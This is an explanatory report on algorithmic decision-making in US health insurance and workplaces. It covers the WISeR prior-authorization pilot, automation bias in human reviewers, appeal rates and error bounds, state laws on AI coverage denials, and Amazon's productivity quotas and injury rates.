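The argument that software speeds up approval is therefore weaker for WISeR than for private insurance. An insurer that already requires approval can use software to shorten the wait. Most of these procedures had no such wait in traditional Medicare before 2026, so even a same-day answer adds a step.

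### Fewer procedures

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of WISeR's effects in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. They used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country during the first half of the year. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, reports the raw changes:

| Services | WISeR states | Other states |
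|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections in the spine | −7% | +14% |
| Other services in the trial | −22% | −4% |
| Services that CMS planned to include but left out | −2% | +5% |

Relative to other states, use of the injections fell by about 15 percent and use of the other services in the trial by about 20 percent. Use of the services that CMS left out (last row) showed no significant change. If something other than the trial had reduced these kinds of treatment in the six states, use of those services would probably have fallen sharply too.

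The comparison with other states also helps isolate WISeR's effect on spending for skin substitutes. On the day WISeR began, CMS set a flat price for these products that it expected to cut spending on them by 90 percent, according to Think Global Health. Comparing Medicare's spending before and after that day would therefore count savings from the price cut as savings from WISeR.

The study provides good evidence that WISeR reduced treatment, but the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* states that the study can't determine whether patients needed the care they missed. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of AI, since requiring approval from human reviewers might have reduced treatment just as much. The drop in treatment shrank between the first and second quarters, perhaps because doctors learned how to document their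 requests or because some patients got their treatment late.

### Expansion or repeal

CMS's original June 2025 plan for WISeR lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. Delays in those services could do much more damage than delays in treating chronic back pain. Sutton said in June 2026 that the agency was not considering any changes to the list but would keep assessing whether it needed any.

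GAO concluded in May that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress first. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would bar federal spending on the trial, but it stalled. In July the Senate voted 50–46 against considering a repeal. The trial continues under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026, and opponents could try to end the trial's funding in the next one.

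## What human reviewers and appeals correct

Insurers that use automated decision systems usually point to two safeguards: a person makes the final decision, and patients can appeal a denial. UnitedHealth says that physicians decide when coverage ends, and CMS says that in WISeR, clinicians make every decision not to pay. Employers also tend to promise human review but rarely offer an appeal.

### Why reviewers miss errors

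Automation bias often occurs with complacency, which means watching a system less closely because it usually works. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military and explained both as problems of attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). People have limited attention and give little of it to a machine that seldom fails.

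Agreeing with every recommendation can be a sensible way to work. Suppose a program recommends 100 denials and five of them are wrong. A reviewer who agrees with all 100 is right 95 percent of the time. Reading each file for ten minutes would take almost 17 hours, or more than three hours for each error caught. If the software improves, errors become rarer and each one takes longer to find. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites an experiment on what Fabrizio Dell'Acqua called "falling asleep at the wheel", in which experienced recruiters who received high-quality AI advice did worse than inexperienced ones.

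Some reviewers have no time to check decisions, like the Cigna doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each PxDx denial. Performance targets can also discourage reviewers from correcting errors they notice. A naviHealth coordinator whose manager expected stays to be within 1 percent of the forecast might see that a patient needed longer and still have a reason to refer the case for denial. Training the coordinator to spot errors would not remove that incentive.

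### Choosing candidates with biased advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a University of Washington experiment on how racially biased AI advice affects hiring choices. The 528 participants, recruited online, chose candidates for 16 jobs. For each job, they had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and all four were equally qualified. Their names and student group memberships indicated their race. The fifth candidate was unqualified, so choosing him showed that a participant wasn't paying attention.

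Each participant first chose without advice, then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice in random order. The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias. They based the moderate level on how often three real language models preferred White candidates. At the severe level, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

Anyone who picked three of the four qualified candidates had to choose more from one group than another. The table shows how often that group was White for jobs paying $110,000 or more.

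| AI advice | AI favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. In low-paid jobs, they followed severely biased advice about 85 percent of the time.

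These figures give impact ratios that fail the four-fifths rule, even though a person made every choice. A participant who favours White candidates picks both White candidates and one of the other two. With severe bias for White candidates, each White candidate therefore had about a 95 percent chance of an interview and each of the others about 55 percent, a ratio of 0.58. With moderate bias, the ratio was 0.71.

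However, participants never had to accept a weaker candidate to follow the AI, because the four qualified candidates were equally good and the AI never recommended the unqualified one. The experiment shows that people let software break ties, not that they would accept a clearly weaker candidate because the software preferred him. The finding still matters because ties are common when hundreds of people apply. The participants were also not professional recruiters, and the researchers excluded the 15 percent of trials in which participants chose the unqualified candidate.

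Before choosing, some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task used here to measure how strongly people link race with status. The University of Washington (2025) reported that bias fell by 13 percent in this group. In the paper this is only a trend, because none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

Doubting the AI's advice protected participants from some biases more than others. Those who said the advice was unimportant changed their choices by only 4 percent on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, such as White men in well-paid jobs. When the bias went against those stereotypes, they changed their choices by 49 percent. Kyra Wilson, who led the study, concluded, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

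### Professionals who overrule the software

Professionals don't always follow software so closely. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment for the European Commission with 1,411 human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants performed. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans.

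Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice, and report no automation bias.

The generic AI, which was biased, still influenced decisions. Participants without AI favoured women. Those using the fair AI did not, and those using the generic AI discriminated against women. The researchers had told participants using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as others followed the fair one. The AI's influence on each choice was weak, but it was enough to change which group did better overall.

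This result probably differs from the American one because of the task. The European applicants varied in education, income and interview score, so participants had other reasons to choose between them.

The best evidence for human review comes from real recruiting. Kaya and Bogers studied 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software offered recruiters a list of 100 people from a CV database. Recruiters could use or ignore the list, and could also search for themselves. The system hid candidates' names, photos and gender.

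In the 37,070 searches where recruiters looked at the list, automatically contacting the software's top candidates would have made women 0.71 times as likely as men to be contacted. After recruiters made their own selections and searches, the ratio was 0.85, so their corrections removed about half of the gap. When recruiters ignored the list, the ratio was 0.81, but they chose when to do so, and those vacancies may have differed from the others. The ratios also compare women and men across the whole database, whether or not they suited the job, so the remaining gap may not all be discrimination. Kaya works for Jobindex.

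### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Experiments on diagnosis show that wrong AI advice can mislead doctors too. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six fictitious patients. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician.

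Half of the physicians received error-free suggestions and scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning. The others, whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases, scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases were about 28 points lower. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

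The effect was smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, the advice moved their estimates across a 25 percent threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgment in 38. Time pressure left the rate of harmful changes at about 7 percent but appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

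None of these doctors was reviewing claims for an insurer. A claims reviewer usually sees only a file, and often has to decide whether missing evidence means a patient doesn't qualify. The closest thing to direct evidence is UnitedHealthcare's 2021 test of software for its reviewers. Reviews became shorter and denials rose, but the test was ambiguous.

### What makes review more reliable

Explaining the software's advice does not always help people catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. Software can also withhold its advice when it is unsure, but *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) found that this led clinicians to miss more conditions.

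Giving reviewers information that the software didn't have is more promising. The Danish recruiters could search the whole database, not just the people the AI had suggested. According to *CHI-Bench* (2026), an insurer's physician who reviews a request may call the patient's doctor. That call could reveal that a patient did have physiotherapy at another clinic.

Reviewers also need to know when to disagree with the AI and whether their decisions were right. The professionals in the European study asked for guidance on overriding the AI and complained that they never learned how their decisions turned out. In interviews, they put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. TechDispatch (2025), a European guidance document, lists as mistaken the assumption that human overseers know what to do, are able to do it and have suitable intentions.

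The share of recommendations that reviewers override is a poor measure of how well they check them. An override rate of 1 percent could mean excellent software or inattentive staff. An employer or insurer could test its reviewers by adding known errors to the queue, much as the Pakistani trial did, and counting how many they catch. It would have to remove those cases before they affected anyone.

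### How many denials patients appeal

In 2024, the latest year with full counts, Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests and fully or partly denied 4.1 million, or 7.7 percent, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. That is roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 full or partial reversals, which leaves about 3.6 million denials unchallenged.

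KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) provides newer figures. In 2025, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 percent of standard requests and reversed 67 percent of the denials that people appealed. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals. The higher denial rate is not good evidence of an increase, because KFF weighted the 2025 figures by each insurer's membership. This gives more influence to UnitedHealth, which receives few requests per member but denies a large share of them.

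A reversal may mean only that the first request lacked a document, as may be true of the WISeR requests that succeeded on a second try. Overturn rates also depend on who checks the insurer's decisions. In 2025, the rate was 47 percent in Medicaid plans and 43 percent in marketplace plans. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this gives Medicare Advantage insurers a reason to examine appeals more carefully.

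### What an overturn rate leaves out

The success rate of appeals covers only the denials that people chose to appeal, so it may not match the error rate for all denials. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100 and they win 80. If those appeals were decided correctly, 80 of the appealed denials were wrong and 20 were right. The other 900 were never reviewed, so the number of errors among them is unknown.

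| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials out of 1,000 | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 8% |
| 20% | 260 | 26% |
| 50% | 530 | 53% |
| 80% | 800 | 80% |
| 100% | 980 | 98% |

The same limits can be calculated for any insurer. If *a* is the share of denials appealed and *o* is the overturn rate:

a × o ≤ share of denials that were wrong ≤ 1 − a × (1 − o)

In 2024, 11.5 percent of Medicare Advantage denials were appealed, and 80.7 percent of those were overturned. Between 9 and 98 percent of all denials could therefore have been wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were. The true figure is probably well below 80 percent, because doctors have more reason to appeal when they have strong evidence.

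Independent reviewers can estimate more precisely how many denials are wrong by checking a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed. The inspector general did this in a 2022 report on 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers and found that 13 percent of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample came from one week in June 2019, so the share may be different now. At that rate, 4.1 million denials a year would include more than 500,000 requests that met the rules.

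### The 90 percent and 0.2 percent figures

The best-known allegation about nH Predict is that it has a 90 percent error rate. BenefitsPRO (2023) reports that this figure comes from the complaint against UnitedHealth, which says federal administrative law judges reverse about 90 percent of nH Predict denials when patients appeal to them. Patients reach these judges only after losing earlier appeals, so the figure covers only unusually persistent people. UnitedHealth says the lawsuit has no merit.

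The figure also measures coverage decisions, not nH Predict's forecasts. To find the program's error rate, someone would have to compare the days it predicted with the days each patient needed. A forecast can be a week off without leading to a denial, and an insurer can wrongly deny care after an accurate one.

The original *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against UnitedHealth also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal denied claims, and the *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against Humana uses the same number. KFF found a much higher rate, 11.5 percent, but it counted only prior authorization denials. Federal data show that members of marketplace plans appealed just under 0.2 percent of denied claims in 2021, so the complaints' number may describe those plans rather than the ones in the lawsuits.

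If both allegations are true, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 percent. The low appeal rate helps the plaintiffs explain why wrong denials might be profitable, but it also makes their 90 percent figure much weaker evidence about everyone who did not appeal.

### People who never appeal

According to Becker's ASC Review's *Lawsuit alleges UnitedHealth used AI to wrongfully deny claims*, the plaintiffs accuse the company of counting on patients' "impaired conditions, lack of knowledge and lack of resources". Whatever its motive, appealing is hard for patients. Someone recovering from a stroke may have two days to challenge the end of nursing-home coverage, and the family must pay for the stay while they wait. Winning may extend coverage only briefly. Jackie Martin won twice, then went home after a third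 notice that coverage was ending.

Other people have less pressing reasons not to appeal. A $350 laboratory bill may not seem worth months of letters. A doctor may send a new request or prescribe something the insurer covers, and some patients accept that the insurer was right. Official data don't show how common each reason is, because insurers report only totals. The share of denials appealed ranged from 1.6 percent at Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, to 19.9 percent at CVS, so appeal rates seem to depend on the insurer as well as the patient.

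Rejected job applicants usually cannot appeal. An insured patient has a contract that promises coverage, and federal law requires the insurer to reconsider a denial. An applicant has no right to the job and seldom learns the reason for the rejection, and the position may already be filled. Without appeals, employers have no overturn rate to suggest that their software makes mistakes. Colorado will be an exception when its right to human review begins in January 2027.

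### Software that writes appeals

Patients can now give AI a denial letter, their medical records and the insurer's policy, and have it draft an appeal. Services such as Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health were built for this. The time saved could matter most for small bills, which few people would otherwise dispute.

There is little evidence on whether these tools win appeals. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) examined a related task, letters asking an insurer to approve treatment, and found strong clinical content but weak administrative parts. That weakness could lead to denials, since missing paperwork is one reason insurers deny requests that qualify. A vendor's published success rate would also need to be compared with the average for similar appeals. For example, a service that won 80 percent of its Medicare Advantage cases would have done no better than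 the 2024 average.

If the tools lead more people to appeal, overturn rates may fall even as more patients get care. Suppose patients in the earlier example appealed 300 of the 1,000 denials instead of 100, and won 180 instead of 80. The overturn rate would drop from 80 to 60 percent, but 100 more people would have their treatment covered. The range of possible error rates would also narrow, to between 18 and 88 percent.

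## Laws on automated coverage decisions

An appeal can correct a wrong denial, but only for a patient who files one. Since 2023, regulators and legislators have also written rules on how insurers may use software to deny coverage. The rules that protect a patient depend mainly on the patient's type of insurance.

### Medicare's rule on individual circumstances

CMS issued a rule for Medicare Advantage plans in April 2023 that took effect on 1 January 2024, according to DLA Piper's *CMS issues FAQ to Medicare Advantage organizations* (2024). A plan must follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and may write its own only where Medicare's are incomplete. It must also consider the patient's circumstances when deciding whether care is medically necessary, and a health professional must review any denial for lack of medical necessity.

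Plans may still use software. CMS explained the limits in a February 2024 memo, apparently in response to lawsuits against insurers, according to Manatt's *CMS Weighs in on the Use of Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*. AAMC, the association of American medical schools, reported that a program breaks the rule if it determines coverage from "a larger data set" instead of the patient's history, the doctor's recommendations or the clinical notes. The Heart Rhythm Society (2024) quotes CMS as holding the plan responsible for its software's compliance, so the plan remains responsible even if it bought the program from a vendor.

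The memo also covers forecasts like those of nH Predict. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need post-acute care, but it cannot stop paying because of the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient and find that she no longer meets Medicare's criteria. The 84-year-old with a broken hip was forecast to be discharged on day 17. If she still needs daily therapy that she can get only in a nursing home, the plan has to keep paying. But the plan may use the forecast to decide when to reassess her.

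The rule came too late to help Gene Lokken and Glennette Kell, whose coverage ended in 2022 and 2023. In 2024, CMS proposed further rules on bias in the AI that Medicare Advantage plans use, but KFF reports that the Trump administration did not finalize them.

### Four kinds of state law

KFF's April 2026 map showed nine states with laws on AI in coverage decisions, according to Digital Health Insights. The number has since grown. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), an article for health-plan staff, lists 13 states, and Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) adds Minnesota and Indiana, for a total of 15. The laws in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect on 1 January 2027.

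That total includes some weak cases. Indiana's law covers only downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. RISE counts Connecticut, but in September 2026 the state's comptroller, who had just set AI rules for state employees' plans, was still asking legislators to regulate AI in all state-regulated plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*).

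Most of the laws require a human decision, disclosure, audits or reports to a regulator, and many require several of these. Some also forbid discrimination or limit what insurers may do with patients' data.

California's SB 1120, passed in 2024, is the best-known law requiring a human decision. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The ban covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so it applies to a simple list of codes like Cigna's. Nebraska's law, by contrast, covers decisions based solely on an "artificial intelligence-based algorithm", according to Mondaq, and an insurer could argue that a fixed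 list is not one.

SB 1120 added its software rules to a statute that already regulated coverage reviews. Under that statute, a denial letter to a doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. An insurer also cannot stop ongoing care until it has notified the treating doctor and the doctor has agreed to a care plan. That second rule would strongly protect people in nursing homes, but most of them are old enough for Medicare, and state law doesn't govern Medicare Advantage coverage.

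SB 1120 also prohibits software from basing its determination "solely on a group dataset". An insurer could argue that even nH Predict complies, because it starts from a patient's own details. CMS's requirement to reassess the patient is harder to satisfy with a forecast.

Utah's SB 319 relies more on disclosure. Insurers will have to tell the state insurance department if they use AI to review requests, and explain this in plain language on their websites, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). They must also publish approval and denial statistics, RISE reports. Patients won't be able to tell from a general website notice whether AI affected their own requests.

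Texas lets its insurance commissioner audit and inspect an automated system at any time. An audit could reveal information that patients cannot get themselves, since the court in the UnitedHealth case refused to order disclosure of nH Predict's source code and data. For instance, an inspector could submit the same medical file twice with one fact changed and compare the results. The power would be of little use, though, if the department lacks staff who can run such tests.

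Washington requires insurers to report what percentage of their prior authorization denials AI aided. If AI aided 300 of an insurer's 1,000 denials one year and 600 of its 2,000 the next, the insurer would report 30 percent both times, even though its denials had doubled. The percentage may also miss software that approves the easy requests and leaves the rest for people to refuse. Under Maryland's HB 1563, insurers report their denials every quarter, and the commissioner can investigate a significant increase without anyone having to identify AI's role.

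### Employer plans and Medicare

An employer can offer health coverage by buying insurance, which is subject to state insurance law. It can also self-fund, which means that it pays the claims itself and often hires an insurer just to process them. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) overrides state laws that relate to employee benefit plans. It exempts state insurance laws but forbids states to treat a self-funded plan as an insurer.

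KFF concludes that ERISA would probably override state AI laws on claims review for self-funded employer plans, which cover most workers with employer insurance. InsuranceNewsNet's *States try to rein in health insurers' claim denials, with mixed results* reports that state law does not cover 156 million people with employer coverage. That figure is too high if it includes people whose employers buy insurance, which states can regulate.

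ERISA also limits what patients can win in court. If a plan wrongly refuses a $20,000 operation and the patient can never work again, a court can generally award the $20,000 benefit and perhaps legal fees, but not the lost wages. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026), a review of an article by the law professor Jennifer Oliva, describes how these limits and ERISA's override of state law together leave patients with few ways to obtain coverage they are owed.

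Federal law also overrides nearly all state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, except rules on licensing and financial solvency. For Medicaid managed-care plans, federal rules require "an individual" with suitable expertise to make any denial, but they do not mention AI. States can add conditions through their contracts with these plans.

Three hypothetical Californians need the same back operation, and the same insurer's software proposes denying all three requests. One patient is a self-employed plumber who bought her own plan, one is a warehouse worker whose employer self-funds its health plan, and one is a retired teacher with Medicare Advantage.

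| | Plumber | Warehouse worker | Retired teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | California insurance law | ERISA | Federal Medicare law |
| Must a clinician make or review the first denial? | Yes | No explicit rule, but the plan must consult one on appeal | Yes |
| Rule on software | Must use individual clinical information; cannot deny | None specific to software | May assist, but the plan must consider individual circumstances |
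| Regulator | State | US Labor Department | CMS |
| Outside review | On request | On request | Automatic if the plan rejects an appeal |

Suppose the insurer's doctor signs all three denials without opening the records. The plumber can complain to the state that the insurer broke an explicit rule. The warehouse worker can argue that he did not get the "full and fair" review ERISA requires, but the Labor Department has not explained what that phrase means when a plan uses AI. The teacher's plan has broken Medicare's rule, and she would normally challenge the denial through Medicare's appeals process.

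The warehouse worker would have the plumber's protections if his employer had bought insurance instead. His membership card might show the same insurer's name either way, so he may not know which rules apply to him.

### When a clinician signs what software proposes

Many of these laws prohibit denials by AI alone. The effect of this prohibition depends on what else the law requires of the person who signs the denial. Without further requirements, a physician could receive the software's summary of each case with a proposed denial and approve one every few seconds.

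| State | What the law requires | Is a quick signature enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Not "solely" AI; a clinical peer takes part and AI cannot supersede that person's judgment | Arguably, if the physician agrees with the software |
| Utah | Independent medical judgment | No, but a lack of independence is hard to prove |
| California and Washington | Review of the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | No, if the physician never looked at them |
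| Texas | Software may not make a denial "wholly or partly" | Unclear, because a proposal may or may not count as part of the denial |

The last column is an interpretation of the wording, not a court's ruling. The word "solely" in Georgia's law comes from the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026), and the American Medical Association quotes the Texas wording in its summary of state laws.

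California's and Washington's lists are the most useful because a regulator can check them. Computer logs may show whether the physician opened the patient's records and for how long. Physicians who averaged 1.2 seconds per denial, as in Cigna's documents, are very unlikely to have read the records. But a physician can open every file and still defer to the software because of automation bias. A regulator couldn't detect that from any of the requirements in the table, but could test for it by checking a random sample of signed denials.

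The ban on AI-only denials may also affect few insurers directly, since far more of them report using AI to approve requests than to deny them. Many insurers also pledged in 2025 that medical professionals would review denials involving clinical questions. For a company that already does this, the law mainly lets a regulator enforce the promise. That still matters because the patients suing UnitedHealth have had to rely on the wording of their plan documents.

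Most of the laws also apply only to decisions about medical necessity. A different rule, or none, may apply when an insurer refuses a claim because the plan excludes the treatment, or pays less by downcoding the claim. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require human review of downcoding.

### Little enforcement so far

State regulators can punish violations. California's can impose administrative penalties, according to the California State Assembly, and SB 1120 requires them to check compliance during periodic surveys of health plans. But neither KFF's May 2026 brief nor Manatt Health's mid-2026 review mentions a fine against an insurer under the new AI laws. Several of the laws had not yet taken effect, so it is too early to judge them all by the lack of reported fines. Fines may also do little to deter large insurers, which can easily absorb them, according to InsuranceNewsNet's article.

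The clearest result for patients came from ERISA, a much older law. In the bulk-denial case that ended with a compensation fund, the Labor Department accused the claims administrator of breaking ERISA's claims rules and its fiduciary duty to act in members' interests. The department had to show only that the administrator had failed to assess each claim, not that it had used AI. The case is unusual. KFF notes that fiduciary standards have rarely been applied to employer health plans, and that members' lawsuits against employers on this basis have not succeeded.

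Outside review can also help patients without anyone having to prove whether or how AI was involved in a denial. Pennsylvania lets patients request an independent review through an online form after an insurer denies a service, but a review happens only if the patient asks for one.

### Doctors, insurers and regulators

The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organization, adopted a policy in 2023 calling for a person to examine the patient's records before any denial. It also wants reviewers to have relevant expertise and no incentive to refuse care. The association and lawmakers were still objecting to automated denials in August 2026, according to Yesil Science's *Insurers Face Backlash Over Automated Care Denials* (2026). Tanya Spirtos, then president of the California Medical Association, supported SB 1120, saying AI "should never replace the expertise and compassion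 of a trained physician", the California State Senate reported. Doctors also have a financial interest in opposing denials, which can leave them unpaid.

Insurers' trade groups defend automation mainly as a way to speed up approvals, which the state laws generally allow. The stronger objection to the laws is the cost of complying with many versions. RISE notes that insurers operating in several states face different disclosure formats, audit expectations and reporting dates. It also finds that the same few requirements recur, so an insurer that documents a real clinical review of each denial would already meet much of what the states ask for.

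Insurance regulators have mostly tried to apply existing laws. By April 2026, at least 25 states had issued guidance based on a 2023 template from the regulators' national association. The template requires insurers to keep written policies on their use of AI and allows regulators to ask for test results, including results for outside vendors' software. It covers every kind of insurance and, unlike SB 1120, does not reserve medical-necessity denials for clinicians.

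### Federal bills

By mid-2026, Congress had not passed a law specifically on insurers' use of AI in coverage decisions. The most relevant proposals would change how far states may regulate AI. The White House wants Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while preserving general consumer protections. KFF warns that this could cancel state rules on prior authorization.

Whether a federal AI law would override California's SB 1120 would depend on the bill's details. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would place a three-year block on state laws about developing AI models. It explicitly exempts laws on how companies use AI, so SB 1120 would probably stay in force. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would also override state AI laws, but it would let people sue over harm from AI. Neither draft had become law when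 Manatt Health reviewed them.

The stalled House bill against WISeR also covers similar AI trials, but it would affect only traditional Medicare. The Labor Department might bring the quickest improvement for people in self-funded employer plans by stating, in guidance or a new regulation, that a "full and fair" review requires a clinician to read the patient's records.

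## Quotas, pay and dismissal set by software

Warehouse software can assess the same worker every few seconds for years, whereas job applicants and patients may encounter an automated decision system only a few times. Algorithmic management usually works as a loop. Software measures what workers do, compares it with a target and warns those who fall short. A manager then retrains or dismisses some of them, or the software closes their accounts. The employer also adjusts the target, often using the latest measurements.

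Every step can introduce a mistake. The software may record a jammed conveyor belt as idleness, or an employer may set a target that ignores a worker's injury. If the target follows the average pace, workers who speed up to avoid a warning make the target harder for everyone else.

### Amazon's rates and idle time

The most detailed account of such a loop is *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), which the majority staff of the Senate's labour committee (HELP) wrote under its chairman, Bernie Sanders. The staff interviewed 135 current and former Amazon workers. People who volunteer to talk to an injury investigation are unlikely to be typical, but the staff also obtained 285 of Amazon's own documents.

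Amazon uses three main measures. The first is the rate, or tasks per hour. Workers reported being expected to put away up to 350 items an hour, pick up to 450 or seal up to 600 small packages, one every six seconds. The second, takt time, is the number of seconds between scans. The third is unknown idle time, which Amazon counts once a worker has been inactive for a total of 30 minutes in a shift without a reason it accepts. After an hour, it becomes "time off task".

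A packer near St. Louis received a card that allowed 37 seconds for each order. She had to pack 80 orders an hour, which would take 49 minutes at that speed. The other 11 minutes had to cover jams, questions and trips to the toilet.

One of Amazon's spreadsheets records a warning given to an employee in December 2023. The software had counted 48 minutes of unknown idle time, and the employee explained that he had needed the toilet several times. His manager decided to excuse 14 minutes for walking there and back and gave him a written warning for the other 34.

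Amazon compares each worker's speed every week with that of others doing the same job in the same building, and the slowest 5 percent may face discipline. Repeated discipline leads to dismissal, although Amazon told the committee that this rarely happens. Amazon denies having fixed quotas. It says that it bases its expectations on what a site's team "is actually accomplishing in any given week", adjusted for things like the season, and that the vast majority of workers meet them.

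A target of that kind rises and falls with the workers' own speed. Suppose the slowest five of 100 packers each fill 60 boxes an hour and the sixth slowest fills 65. If everyone except the sixth speeds up by a tenth, the other five will fill 66, and the sixth will become the slowest of the 100 without having slowed down. In 2020 Amazon's system flagged workers only if their rate was also no more than half the expected rate, a limit that would protect all six of these packers. The committee could not establish whether that limit still applies.

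Amazon also lets workers play on-screen games in which they advance by working faster. An internal checklist for managers stated that people who used the games became 20 percent more productive over time. Amazon says the games are voluntary and not intended to speed anyone up.

### Injuries in the warehouses

US employers must report to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, any injury that needs more than first aid. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) uses these records to calculate injury rates for Amazon's warehouses and delivery facilities. The centre, a coalition of unions, campaigns against Amazon's safety record, but the injury data come from Amazon's own reports.

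| Injuries per 100 full-time workers | Worker missed days | Worker moved to lighter duties | All recorded injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| 2022 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| 2023 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| 2024 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

Amazon emphasizes the first column, where the rate has more than halved. The rate in the second column rose over the same period, so the combined rate of these more serious injuries barely changed. A worker who strains their back and spends a month on easier tasks keeps earning, which may be better than staying at home, but Amazon has not prevented the injury. The Nation (2024) pointed out that Amazon's safety report left out the light-duty rate. An Amazon representative told the magazine that the reporting categories are "subjective".

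In 2024 Amazon's warehouses recorded 6.2 injuries per 100 workers, compared with 3.7 at other companies' warehouses. Amazon's workers were less likely than others to miss days of work because of injuries and at least three times as likely to be moved to lighter duties. Senate staff found that Amazon's overall injury rate was nearly double that of other warehouses every year from 2017 to 2023.

Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have more than 1,000 employees, because its own warehouses average 1,400. That group's rate was 5.4 injuries per 100 workers in 2023, still below Amazon's. Amazon employed nearly 80 percent of the people in the group, so the group's rate mostly reflects Amazon's own. Amazon has a better case on its delivery operations, where it reported 6.3 injuries per 100 workers the same year, compared with an industry average of 9.7.

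Some injuries may also be missing from the records. Workers told the committee that Amazon's first-aid staff delayed sending them to outside doctors, which can keep an injury below the reporting threshold. Amazon denies this and says an OSHA investigation of its record-keeping found only small clerical errors.

In 2021 Amazon said it would halve its injury rate by 2025, to about 3.3. It later reported that its 2025 rate fell by 16 percent in US warehouses and 19 percent in US delivery operations. Applying those reductions to the 2024 figures gives an overall rate of about 5, which is a substantial improvement in one year but still well above the target.

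### Whether speed causes the injuries

Amazon's warehouses could have more injuries for reasons other than pace, such as the goods they handle or the number of new staff. Amazon argues that its deliveries have become faster while injuries have fallen. It attributes the faster deliveries to storing products closer to customers, not to pushing people harder. If so, delivery times are a poor measure of how fast a picker works, and the trend doesn't show whether a faster pace causes more injuries.

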